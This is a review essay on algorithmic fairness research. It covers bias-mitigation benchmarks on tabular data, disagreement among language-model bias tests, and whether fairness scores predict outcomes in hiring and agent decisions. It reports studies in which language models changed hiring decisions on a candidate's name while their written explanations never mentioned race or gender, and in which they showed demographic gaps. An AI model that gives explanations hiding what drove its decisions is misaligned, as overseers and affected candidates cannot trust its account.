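The COMPAS result does not refute ProPublica. ProPublica examined the commercial tool's actual scores and compared Black and white defendants. Cooper and colleagues trained new models and put all non-white defendants in one group, which could hide differences among them. They also studied gaps in error rates, so a large difference in selection rates could remain. Their result is a good reason to distrust small studies of newly trained models, but not a reason to think existing systems are fair.

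### Comparing mitigation methods

Noise and flawed data would matter less if one mitigation method clearly beat the others. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 17 methods, several of them versions of the same algorithm. They applied the methods to seven types of model and eight tasks from Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Bank Marketing and a set of medical survey data, and ran each combination 50 times.

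The 17 methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases and significantly reduced performance in 53%. In 25% of cases, both fairness and performance got worse. Only seven of the methods improved fairness in more than half of cases.

The 46% is an average over four metrics. Methods narrowed the gap in selection rates in 59% of cases, the gap in true positive rates in 52%, and the gap in overall error rates in only 24%. Few of the methods are designed to reduce the gap in overall error rates. Without that metric, the average would be about 54%, which is still poor for methods meant to improve fairness.

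Chen and colleagues also compared the methods with a crude alternative, which replaces a random share of a model's predictions with the most common answer. If it replaces all of them, everyone gets the same answer, so the gap in selection rates disappears but the model becomes useless. Any serious method should lose less accuracy than the crude one for the same reduction in the gap. Reweighing did best, either beating the crude alternative or improving both fairness and performance in 77% of cases, compared with 13% for the worst method.

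These results have several weaknesses. One of the eight tasks measures the gap between men and women in German Credit, but people's sex cannot be determined from that dataset. The 50 runs are not independent because they reuse the same records in different combinations, so the significance tests probably overstate the certainty of the results. The three simplest types of model used default settings.

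Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, show how much settings matter. An earlier benchmark had tested methods under a single set of hyperparameters (the choices a researcher makes before training, such as network size) and named HSIC the best overall. Ganesh and colleagues tried the same seven in-processing methods with seven sets of hyperparameters for each dataset. They also varied the strength of the fairness penalty and the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training.

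Ganesh and colleagues compared seven methods and found that none was clearly best. On Adult, HSIC did best under the earlier benchmark's settings, but two other methods matched or beat it under different settings. HSIC did less well on COMPAS and German Credit, probably because it compares people within each small batch of training data, and the batches for these datasets contained few people. When they compared only the best results from each method, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on German Credit.

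Taking the best of many runs favors methods with erratic results, because they are more likely to produce a lucky run. But the study makes it hard to believe any paper that claims its method is better after testing competing methods with only one set of hyperparameters.

Mitigation can also make decisions about individuals more arbitrary, even when it treats groups more equally. Ganesh and colleagues measured the share of people whose prediction changed between models of similar accuracy. On Adult, the share was 17% with ordinary training and 28% to 47% with the seven fairness methods.

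### A simple method does as well as the rest

In 2016, Hardt and colleagues introduced a post-processing method that adjusts a finished model's decisions separately for each group. Many later papers reported improving on it. Cruz and Hardt argue that those comparisons were unfair to the method. Hardt is defending a method he helped invent, but the code and results are public.

Researchers usually required post-processing to make error rates exactly equal across groups, while rival methods only reduced the gap. If post-processing reaches 78% accuracy with no gap and a rival reaches 80% with a gap of 5 points, the rival may be the better method, or it may be more accurate only because it leaves a larger gap. Cruz and Hardt wrote a version of post-processing that can leave any chosen gap, so the two methods can be compared with both at 5 points.

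Rival methods also often started from a more accurate model. To remove this advantage, Cruz and Hardt invented "unprocessing". They take a model trained for fairness, keep its scores and choose the cut-off for each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how accurate the scores are, and they can then apply post-processing to the same scores.

They trained about 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from the US Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey. For each of five census tasks, they compared 1,000 models, which used 20 combinations of standard and fairness methods, each with 50 random choices of hyperparameters. They then post-processed the most accurate model. At every size of gap, the post-processed model matched or beat all the others within the margin of error.

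The more complicated methods did help on three of the five tasks, where a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate underlying scores. Post-processing alone would not have produced those scores, and the fairness methods may have done so because they use more computing.

This study helps explain why equalised-odds post-processing was among the methods that most often damaged performance in Chen and colleagues' comparison. They used a version that aimed for complete equality and compared it with methods that stopped short of it.

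Cruz and Hardt tested only one fairness criterion, equalised odds, and only tabular data. Post-processing also requires knowing each person's group when making a decision, which the law may forbid in lending or hiring. When the law allows this and the aim is equal error rates, post-processing is the sensible place to start, and anyone proposing a more complicated method should have to show that it does better.

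### Whether one group's gain is another's loss

A gap between groups can close because the disadvantaged group does better, the advantaged group does worse, or both. Earlier studies of image and language models found mostly levelling down, in which methods made results worse for the advantaged group without helping the disadvantaged one. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in tabular data. The study has the same first author as the 17-method comparison.

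They applied eight methods to 32 tasks with one protected attribute, using the same five older datasets. They ran each of the 256 combinations of method and task 20 times.

| Measure | Advantaged group: rose | Advantaged group: fell | Disadvantaged group: rose | Disadvantaged group: fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 19 | 133 | 164 | 8 |
| True positive rate | 19 | 130 | 142 | 11 |
| False positive rate | 17 | 117 | 156 | 7 |

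The remaining combinations showed no significant change. Chen and colleagues call the overall pattern zero-sum because the disadvantaged group usually gained and the advantaged group usually lost. Tasks with two protected attributes gave similar results. The researchers suggest that methods for tabular data may carry over better from training data to new people than methods for images or text.

"Zero-sum" is a little too strong, since the gains and losses were not equal. With equalised-odds post-processing, the average selection rate fell from 48.9% to 46.5% for advantaged groups and rose from 34.8% to 39.2% for disadvantaged ones. But when an employer has a fixed number of jobs, selecting more people from one group means selecting fewer from another, whatever method it uses.

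Chen and colleagues also applied MirrorFair, one of the newer methods, only to the disadvantaged group. Compared with applying it to everyone, this gave the advantaged group a higher selection rate in 19 of 32 tasks and left the disadvantaged group's rate unchanged in 31. Accuracy was similar in 28 tasks, but the remaining gap in selection rates was larger in 16. The change also required selecting about one more person in every hundred overall, which a bank with money to lend could do but a programme with exactly 500 places could not.

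The study counts any favourable prediction as a benefit, which is often doubtful. The higher false positive rates mean that more unqualified people from disadvantaged groups were selected, and someone who gets a loan they cannot repay may end up worse off. On Adult, the favourable prediction is a high income, and people gain nothing from being predicted to have one. The results show how predictions shift between groups, but not who would gain or lose if an institution used those predictions.

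### What holds on newer data

Claims that a particular method is best most clearly fail to hold up. Rankings change with the income threshold, how the data is prepared and the hyperparameters, and would probably do so on newer datasets too. Claims about how much accuracy a model loses when it is made fairer on Adult partly reflect that dataset's unusual income threshold. Small gaps found in a single model trained on COMPAS or German Credit may be noise.

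Unfairness can persist with newer, better data and less noise. Cruz and Hardt's most accurate model for predicting income from the 2018 census data had an equalised-odds gap of 38 points between the most different of four racial groups, and 16 points between Black and white people alone. The dataset has 1.6 million records, so sampling error is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Each figure is the largest gap between any two of the groups compared in either true or false positive rates, so it will tend to exceed the two-group figures that Cooper and colleagues report.

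Ding and colleagues used the same census survey to create five prediction tasks for every US state and Puerto Rico, covering 2014 to 2018. Some of their findings could not have come from older datasets. The size of the fairness gaps and the effect of methods for reducing them varied greatly between states. When they trained a model in one state and tested it in another, accuracy and fairness could each improve or worsen. Fairness was more stable than accuracy over time, though five years is a short period. Larger datasets did not necessarily reduce the gaps.

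A method that works in California therefore needs testing again in Texas. The measurements support Selbst and colleagues' warning about portability, even in an ordinary setting where the questions and the definition of income were the same in every state.

Newer data can still be a poor test of fairness. One of the census tasks is to predict whether someone's journey to work takes more than 20 minutes, which an institution is unlikely to use to decide what a person deserves. The mortgage records that Cooper and colleagues used are more relevant because they concern real lending, but they may reflect any discrimination in past decisions. The zero-sum pattern has not yet been tested in a comparable way, because the 2025 study used none of the newer datasets.

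### Evidence that would restore confidence

A convincing study would use recent records from an institution that makes the kind of decision being studied. The researchers would publish their code, explain every exclusion and keep small groups in the results. If the outcome depends on a threshold, they would report results for several thresholds.

They would then train the ordinary model many times on different samples and report the size and direction of the gap each time. If the gap ranges from 5 points in one group's favour to 7 in the other's, a drop from 7 to 3 in a single run is not evidence that a method works. Cooper and colleagues trained several million models in about ten hours, so computing time is not a good reason to skip this step on tabular data.

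Researchers should give each mitigation method the same number of attempts to find good hyperparameters, choosing them on one set of people and measuring the results on another. They should include post-processing in the comparison and set it to stop at the same gap between groups as the other methods. They should report results for each group separately, including anyone on whom the system abstained.

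Finally, they should repeat the test in another place and a later year without adjusting the method. If the method reduced the gap by more than the variation between ordinary models in most of those tests, that would be good reason to believe it works on data of that kind. If it succeeded only where its designers developed it, an institution elsewhere would have to test it again before relying on it.

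## Do bias tests for language models measure the same thing?

Researchers who work with language models have dozens of bias tests, built on different ideas of what bias is, while those who work with tabular data share a handful of fairness metrics. A developer who announces a good score on one test implies that the model shows little bias in general, and a buyer who compares two models' scores on a test assumes that other tests would rank them similarly. Both rely on the tests measuring roughly the same thing.

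### Early doubts

Many early tests used pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "The Black man was aggressive" and "The White man was aggressive". A model counts as biased if it consistently rates the stereotyped sentence as more likely. In 2021, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined four widely used benchmarks built from contrasting sentences, including WinoBias. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that Blodgett's team catalogued cases where the benchmarks did not make clear what they were measuring.

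Some sentence pairs are poor tests of bias. For example, one sentence might say that an Italian makes good pasta and the other the same of a Finn. A model that assigns the first a higher probability has learned something about cooking, and it is unclear whom this harms. Another pair might replace "grandmother" with "boy", which changes both age and gender, so nobody can tell which change affected the result.

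Researchers also questioned where to look for bias. Some tests examine the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model and check, for example, whether "nurse" lies closer to "woman" than to "man". Others examine an application, such as a system that sorts CVs. In 2021, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the two kinds of measure across hundreds of trained models and found no reliable correlation that held across tasks and languages. A year later, Pieter Delobelle and colleagues reported that internal measures also correlate poorly with one another. A developer who weakens the link between "nurse" and "woman" inside a model therefore can't assume that a CV-sorting system built on it has become fairer.

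Most newer tests look only at what a model writes or chooses, but they still vary a great deal. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which started with 137 candidate datasets, separates tests that change only a person's identity in an otherwise identical text from tests that have the model answer a question or continue a passage. The text used in the tests also comes from different sources. Templates give researchers precise control but little variety. Text from Wikipedia or Reddit is more natural but carries its own biases, which are hard to separate from the model's. Text written by crowd workers can carry the workers' biases too. Most of the datasets are in English, although a language with grammatical gender, such as Spanish, can express bias in ways that English cannot.

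### Ten tests on ten models

In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) examined whether such different tests agree. They gave ten tests of gender bias about 40 occupations to the same ten large models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2, which newer models have since overtaken. They rebuilt each test according to its published design, with 12 to 40 items per test and 268 in all, and gave every item to every model three times.

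They converted the results to a common scale, on which a positive score means the result favours men or fits the stereotype and a negative score means it favours women. BBQ and BiasAsker, which asks a model to compare groups, produced almost all neutral answers. The results for the other eight tests follow.

| Test | What the model does | Average score | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Writes descriptions of people | +0.57 | 0.39 |
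| WinoBias | Works out whom a pronoun refers to | +0.27 | 0.57 |
| OpinionQA | Answers a survey of opinions about work | +0.19 | 0.04 |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes yes-or-no decisions about people with male or female names | 0.00 | None |
| BOLD | Continues a piece of text | −0.04 | None |
| Reference Letters | Writes job references | −0.04 | None |
| Hiring | Has to choose between two equal candidates | −0.37 | 0.56 |
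| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | −0.38 | 0.11 |

Guey and colleagues report that all eight tests detected bias, with margins of error that exclude zero, but this overstates the evidence for some of the tests. They measured detection by averaging the absolute values of the models' scores. If ten models had no bias and their scores scattered by chance between −0.1 and +0.1, the average absolute value would be about 0.05, and resampling those ten values would never bring it down to zero. The detection scores for Discrim-Eval (0.04) and Reference Letters (0.14) could easily be noise of this sort, because when the researchers resampled the items, the average score was almost as likely to fall on one side of zero as the other.

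The evidence is much better for the five tests with averages well away from zero. Their direction stayed the same in at least 95% of resamples. BOLD's direction stayed the same in 90%, but its average is too small to matter much.

### How reliable each test was

Two tests cannot agree about which model is more biased if neither gives a stable answer of its own. Guey and colleagues checked this with split-half reliability. They divided a test's items into two halves, scored the models on each half and correlated the two sets of scores. Because half a test is noisier than a whole one, they then applied a standard correction:

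$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2r}{1 + r}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the halves. WinoBias has a correlation of 0.4, which gives a reliability of 0.57, the highest of any test on these ten models. A reliability near 1 would mean that a new set of similar items would rank the models in almost the same order. In the table, "None" marks tests whose halves tended to rank the models in opposite orders, which leaves no usable signal.

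These estimates are themselves very uncertain. The interval for the Hiring test runs from −0.54 to 0.97.

The low figures are also better evidence about this study than about the original tests. The original WinoBias and BBQ have thousands of items, while no test here had more than 40. The tests could easily be made long enough to be more reliable. Guey and colleagues estimate that, to reach a reliability of 0.8 on models this similar, the Hiring test would need about 38 items instead of 12, Marked Personas about 248 instead of 40, and BiasLab about 1,000 instead of 32.

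### Whether the tests rank models alike

To measure agreement, Guey and colleagues used Kendall's $W$, which shows how well several rankings of the same things match. Each test ranks the models, and the researchers add up the ranks that each model receives. If the tests agree, some models get high totals and others low ones. If they disagree, the totals come out similar. For $m$ tests and $n$ models,

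$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

where $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. The result runs from 0 to 1. With three tests and three models, it works like this:

| Ranks from the three tests | Model A | Model B | Model C | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agreement | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 1.00 |
| Partial agreement | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 2, 3 | 0.44 |
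| No agreement | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 0.00 |

Random rankings also agree a little by chance, so the researchers shuffled the ranks 20,000 times to measure how much. For eight tests and nine models (one model refused to answer the Hiring test), the shuffled rankings had an average $W$ of 0.12, and $W$ exceeded 0.23 in 5% of shuffles. The real rankings had a $W$ of 0.07, and 83% of the shuffles agreed at least as well ($p = 0.83$).

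A buyer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a model depending on which test they used. Mistral Large had the highest score on WinoBias (0.83) but showed no net bias on the Hiring test. GPT-5.2 had one of the lowest scores on WinoBias (0.11) but one of the largest in magnitude on Hiring (−0.62).

The result is weaker evidence that the tests measure different things. Noise lowers the correlation between two tests even if they measure exactly the same construct:

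$$\text{expected correlation} \approx \text{true correlation} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

Noise in Marked Personas and BiasLab would shrink a perfect true correlation between them to about 0.21. The same calculation for every pair, counting the three unreliable tests as zero, gives an average of roughly 0.10, but the average would have had to reach about 0.12 for $W$ to pass 0.23. So even if all eight tests measured the same thing, the study might well have found no significant agreement. Guey and colleagues accept that tests this noisy could not be expected to agree, and that their study can rule out strong but not weak agreement.

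### What six weaker models showed

The models might also have been too alike to rank. To test this, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama. The reliability of Marked Personas rose from 0.39 to 0.71, BiasLab's from 0.11 to 0.22 and OpinionQA's from 0.04 to 0.13. The leading models' similar behavior was therefore part of the original problem.

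Agreement between the tests did not improve. For the six tests that the researchers ran on both groups, $W$ was 0.16 among the leading models, 0.13 among all sixteen and 0.11 among the weaker six. None of these values differs from chance. The weaker models scored as more biased overall on only two of the six tests.

Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different constructs, because reliability recovered but agreement did not. The recovery was too small to support that conclusion. At their improved reliabilities, BiasLab and OpinionQA would correlate at only about 0.17 even if they measured the same thing. Discrim-Eval and Reference Letters still had no usable signal, and the researchers did not give the weaker models WinoBias or Hiring, the two most reliable tests on the original ten models. They also chose the weaker models for their lower capability, and nobody knew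 beforehand whether those models were more biased.

### The direction of bias

The direction of the scores is better evidence that the tests measure different things, because noise would not split the results so consistently by task. Models followed the stereotype when they wrote freely or resolved an ambiguous pronoun, but favoured women when they had to choose a candidate or agree or disagree with a statement.

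WinoBias and Hiring tend to rank the nine models in opposite orders, with a rank correlation of about −0.6 in the published scores. With only nine models, this could be due to chance. One possible explanation is that heavy training against stereotypes makes a model less likely to assume that a physician is male and more likely to pick a woman when it has to choose. Such a model would look fair on WinoBias and biased on Hiring if the scale ignores whether the bias favors men or women.

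Guey and colleagues found a sharper version of the same split when they adapted eight of the tests to social class. Models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions, but their descriptions of people still leaned mildly towards the stereotype. The tests' rankings again showed little agreement ($W$ = 0.10, $p$ = 0.82).

For age, the tests did agree somewhat ($W$ = 0.32, $p$ = 0.012), and the split between formats did not hold, as the Hiring test favoured younger candidates. Guey and colleagues gave this agreement little weight because only seven models had complete results, and because it was no longer significant when they dropped tests that barely distinguished between models ($p$ = 0.054 or 0.14, depending on which ones they dropped). But dropping tests also makes agreement harder to detect, so the question remains open for age.

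Two of the ten tests, BiasLab and the Hiring test, were the researchers' own. Of the tests with a clear result, only these two showed a bias favouring women. Leaving out BiasLab did not change the ranking result ($W$ = 0.08), but the claim about direction depends heavily on these two tests, so other researchers should try to reproduce it with their own forced-choice tests. Guey and colleagues have published the model responses and code.

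Refusals complicate the comparison further. Claude Sonnet 4 declined every question in the Hiring test on gender, saying it could not decide from names alone. That may well be the right response, but it dropped the model from the ranking. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose by age but did choose by class. Guey and colleagues suggest reporting refusals as a separate outcome. Counting them as unbiased would reward a model for not answering, while leaving them out removes the model that may have behaved best.

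### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when nearly every model gets the same score, usually the best possible one, so the test no longer distinguishes between models. On BBQ's gender items, all ten models scored within 0.01 of zero. On BiasAsker, the typical model said the groups were equal in 98% of its answers, although Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 45%.

Saturation depends on the models and the topic as well as on the test. BBQ separated models again once the weaker ones were included. It was saturated for social class but not for age, where it showed some of the widest differences between models of any test.

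The models that scored almost zero on BBQ still wrote descriptions of people that fitted gender stereotypes, so their scores don't show that developers have trained this bias out of them. The models may have learned that "unknown" is the safe answer to an obvious question about stereotypes, without becoming less likely to use the stereotypes elsewhere.

### How good reading can pass for fairness

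Another problem with BBQ is that a model can fail to answer "unknown" to an ambiguous question either because it relies on a stereotype or because it has poor reading comprehension.

| | "Unknown" | Follows the stereotype | Goes against it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased model that reads badly | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40% |
| Biased model that reads well | 95 | 5 | 0 | 95% |

The first model shows no preference for the stereotype, while the second follows it every time it names someone. Yet the second model scores far higher on accuracy. BBQ has a separate bias score that can distinguish a tendency to stereotype from ordinary mistakes, but developers report accuracy more often.

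Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found evidence that this happens in practice. They tested 53 models, ranging from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, on 56 benchmarks of ability and safety. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. The correlations with reasoning tests were stronger by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). The pattern held separately for models from before and after October 2024.

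*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, provides similar evidence from a different analysis. It used answers from 100 models to more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks. Without using information about each benchmark's purpose, the method sorted the results along two main dimensions, which corresponded to safety and general reasoning. BBQ aligned much more closely with reasoning than with safety. Neither dimension was specific to bias, so BBQ may still contain information about it. Ai2 says that its findings do not necessarily mean a benchmark is flawed, because a single score can combine several abilities.

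This also helps explain the saturation. Strong models can identify nearly every ambiguous question, so they all score near the top whether or not they have learned a stereotype. The developers of such models are the most likely to publish the score. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only bias result among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5 in August 2025 and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

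### Fifty-six benchmarks

Desai and colleagues asked more broadly whether benchmarks said to measure the same thing rank models similarly. They drew on convergent validity, the idea that a measure should agree with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity, the idea that it should agree less with measures of different constructs. Their team includes Jacobs, Wallach and Chouldechova, who developed much of the measurement approach the study uses.

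The researchers first removed four saturated benchmarks and four whose required answer format had distorted the rankings. They then grouped the other 48 by subject and correlated their rankings of the models. Tests of abilities such as reasoning and knowledge agreed so closely that the study could not tell those abilities apart. Bias tests often agreed weakly, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero.

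Models' bias rankings depended more on which test was used than on which type of bias it was meant to measure. If gender bias and racial bias are real and separate constructs, a model should rank similarly for gender bias on two different tests. Instead, a model's ranks for gender and race on the same test were much more alike than its ranks for gender on two tests. The average correlations differed by 0.72, a large gap on a scale from −1 to 1. Guey and colleagues likewise found that a test's format affected the direction of its results.

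Scores on another test, DecodingTrust-Fair, turned out to be tied to a model's knowledge. The model must use facts such as education, race and gender to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, the same task as in the Adult dataset. The test then compares the predictions for different groups. A model that knows more about actual income inequality may predict a bigger gap and so get a worse fairness score. Whether the bigger gap is bias depends on what someone would use the predictions for.

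Good tests can agree weakly if they measure different things. The bias group had eight scores from six datasets with quite different aims. One dataset checks whether a model makes different moral judgements about men and women. Another, which its creators call a test of difference awareness, checks whether a model treats groups differently when it should, for instance when the law does so. A model that always ignores group membership would do well on most bias tests and badly on that one. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that "bias" may not be a single construct, in which case one should expect low correlations.

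They also note that they did not remove the effect of general ability, which influences scores on many benchmarks. If BBQ measures both bias and reasoning, the much larger differences in reasoning among these 53 models could hide the differences in bias.

### Errors in the audits

Studies that check benchmarks can go wrong too. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own attempt to audit five safety benchmarks, including BBQ, on two small models. They edited the questions to see whether scores changed only when they should, which is sometimes after a change in meaning but never after a mere rewording.

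Several errors would have led to false conclusions without leaving any sign in the results. One set of edits never reached the model because the program saved them in a place it did not later read. This affected every BBQ question the researchers checked, and the models would have looked perfectly stable under rewording because the wording had not changed. On another benchmark, the software could interpret only 44% of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong. While fixing the first problem, the researchers introduced a new error, which they noticed only by inspecting the raw probabilities.

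BBQ also exposed a problem that better software cannot fix. If changing the group in a question does not change the answer, the model may be fair or the test may be too insensitive to detect bias, and it is impossible to tell which from these edits alone.

None of the ten combinations of benchmark and model passed all six checks that Li and colleagues recommend, but none could have, because two of the checks were still only proposals. Their study is small, and they do not claim that the same errors affect studies that correlate one test with another.

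Those studies have similar weaknesses, however. Guey and colleagues rebuilt all ten tests and have not yet compared any rebuilt test with its original on the same models. Desai and colleagues found that one benchmark they later excluded required one-word replies, although 52 of its questions needed two-word answers. The instructions in their test of difference awareness stated that the law forbade models to take protected characteristics into account. A model that followed them would fail to treat groups differently even when it should, so this test's low agreement with the others may be partly due to the instructions.

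Such errors are a reason to repeat the studies but not to dismiss them. The evidence about BBQ is the most reliable because two teams reached the same conclusion with different methods and mostly different benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* found that many benchmarks come with no evidence of validity, so even imperfect checks are useful.

### Whether detection is enough

Defenders of bias tests can reply that the tests are not mainly meant for ranking models. An employer bound by New York City's law on automated hiring tools has to audit the tool it uses, regardless of how other tools would score. Guey and colleagues similarly argue that a well-chosen test can show that a bias exists and its direction, within that test's definition of bias.

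This is a good defence of individual tests. Each of the study's five clear results describes something these models do. Someone who uses a model to write character sketches should take the Marked Personas result seriously, and the opposite result from the Hiring test does not matter to them.

Results from different bias tests should not be treated as confirming one another. A model that describes engineers as men and a model that prefers women for engineering jobs are both biased, but a developer who corrects one of these tendencies may make the other worse. A statement that "eight tests found gender bias" leaves out this conflict. The tests' failure to agree on a ranking is also a problem for buyers who compare models. Until larger studies show agreement, a buyer should use a test that resembles the intended task and ignore small differences in scores.

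### What would show that two tests share a construct

The next study should begin with enough items to make each test reliable by itself, because low agreement between unreliable tests is impossible to interpret. It should then test every subject in every format, for example by measuring bias about gender, age and class each through forced choices, free writing and pronouns. If gender bias is one construct, the three gender tests should agree with one another more than the forced-choice test for gender agrees with the forced-choice tests for age and class.

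Khan and Hadfield-Menell have shown that such a comparison is practical. They studied five tests of whether models give harmful answers, and scored the answers to each test's prompts with every test's scoring method. Changing the scoring method altered the results more than changing the prompts did. For one set of prompts, the test's own scorer rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while the other scorers rated between about 12% and 45% of the same answers unsafe. They also compared rankings by type of harm. Different tests of the same harm agreed more than a single test did across different harms for only four of the ten types, which included fraud and adult content but not privacy or hate. Combining the prompts and scoring methods of bias tests in the same way would show how much of their disagreement comes from the questions and how much from the scoring.

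Researchers can also look at individual answers. Desai and colleagues used a model from educational testing in which the chance that language model $m$ gets item $i$ right depends on only two numbers:

$$\Pr(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the strength of the trait in the language model and $b_i$ is the difficulty of the item. If two tests measure the same trait, one value of $\theta_m$ should predict a model's answers on both about as well as a separate value for each test. Separate values improved the predictions more for pairs of safety tests on the same subject than for pairs of ability tests. This method only works for tests with right and wrong answers, so it cannot be applied directly to free writing. A shared value might also reflect only reading ability, so researchers would have to account for general ability before calling it bias.

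The most direct evidence would come from models whose bias researchers had set themselves. They could train several copies of one model on increasing amounts of text that stereotypes women at work, and train other copies in a way that weakens their reading comprehension without adding stereotypes. Two tests that both measure this bias should rank the first set by the amount of stereotyped text and give the second set roughly equal scores. BBQ accuracy would probably vary across the second set. If the Hiring test and WinoBias each responded to the stereotyped text but in opposite directions, developers would have good reason to report them as separate results. If both tests passed, researchers could say that the tests respond to the same bias, but not yet that either predicts what a model does in realistic tasks.

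## Do good fairness scores predict fair outcomes in use?

Developers test a model before release, but employers, banks and hospitals then use it on people and prompts that the test did not include. Whether a good score carries over to that use is a question of external validity. Most researchers have studied it by making tests more realistic and checking whether the results change. One team has obtained millions of decisions from a hiring tool that employers used.

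### Artificial tests and everyday tasks

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared artificial bias tests, which they call "trick tests", with tasks people might really give a model. All the tests concerned gender and 40 occupations. The artificial ones used WinoBias sentences and a task in which the model continues a phrase such as "accountant is". In the realistic tasks, the model wrote a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a character sketch of someone using a product, or a short paragraph for an English learner. The researchers generated 30 or 64 texts per occupation for each task and used pronouns to class each text as about a man or a woman.

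They calculated three measures. Neutrality is the average gap between the male and female shares, ignoring its direction. Skew keeps the direction, so a positive value means more men. The stereotype measure subtracts the share of texts that go against the stereotype from the share that fit it. Two invented models show why the measures can differ:

| | Carpenters who are men | Nurses who are men | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
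|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Zero is the best score on each measure. Model A follows the stereotype, while Model B makes nearly everyone a man.

Among three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three measures in the artificial tests. Across the nine combinations of measure and realistic task, it was the least biased in only two, while a model chosen at random would be the least biased in three on average. Results were similar for four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM. The realistic tasks did not agree well with one another either, so a developer could not solve the problem by replacing an artificial test such as WinoBias with one realistic task, such as bedtime stories.

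Nine comparisons of three closely related models can't rule out a modest relationship, and both model families are long out of date. Lum and colleagues also wrote the realistic prompts themselves instead of collecting them from users. They did not measure harm, so their study doesn't show whether a story about a male pilot affects what a girl thinks she can become.

### Adding detail to a hiring prompt

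Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, kept the task the same and changed how much information the model received about the employer. They gave language models real résumés from information technology workers and varied the name to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Each prompt also included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In this simple version, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

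The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. In some prompts, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these changes, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The racial gap for Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's description and they answered only yes or no.

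Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the instruction to be selective brought it back. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but they were about the same size after the researchers deleted it.

An employer would not have noticed the bias by reading the models' explanations. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. Removing names may not be enough to prevent bias, because some models also favoured candidates who belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college.

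Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models internally. They used a separate set of artificial examples to find the direction in which a model's internal activity differs between, for example, texts about men and texts about women. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activity to the midpoint along that direction. This usually cut the gap to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, which employers who pay to use a commercial model do not have.

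Even the realistic prompts left out detailed job descriptions, so the gaps in real hiring could be larger or smaller. The models tested also date from 2024 and 2025. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) found GPT-5 the least biased of the models it tested on a later set of open-ended questions designed to bring out bias, which suggests some improvement. That result does not show how GPT-5 would respond to a company's careers page. A good score on a simple hiring test would not show this either, since the older models had also passed one.

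How an employer sets up the task may matter as much as the choice of model. Rozado (2026), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, describes a test in which models showed a gender gap when choosing between two candidates but a smaller one when rating each résumé alone. An audit of one procedure may therefore be weak evidence about the other.

### Decisions by AI agents

Developers increasingly use language models as agents, which take actions as well as answering questions. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on decisions about hiring, lending and medical urgency. The models assessed artificial profiles that were identical except for a name, which suggested one of three racial groups and a gender. The models either decided directly, reasoned first, imagined a debate between an advocate and a sceptic first, or had the option of asking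 for more information.

Across 7,909 decisions, the clearest effect was in hiring, where names suggesting white men received the lowest scores. The effect was only 0.16 to 0.31 of the standard deviation the researchers saw when they repeated the same request. If that standard deviation were 5 points out of 100, the difference would be about 1 point. Karvonen and Marks found an effect in the same direction, but the size of this one gives much less cause for concern.

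An earlier draft of the study mistakenly reported a substantial disparity. It compared the range of scores across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. Even if names have no effect, the average gap between the highest and lowest of six random scores is 2.25 times the average gap between two. The draft found a ratio of about 2.4, so chance could explain nearly all of the reported disparity.

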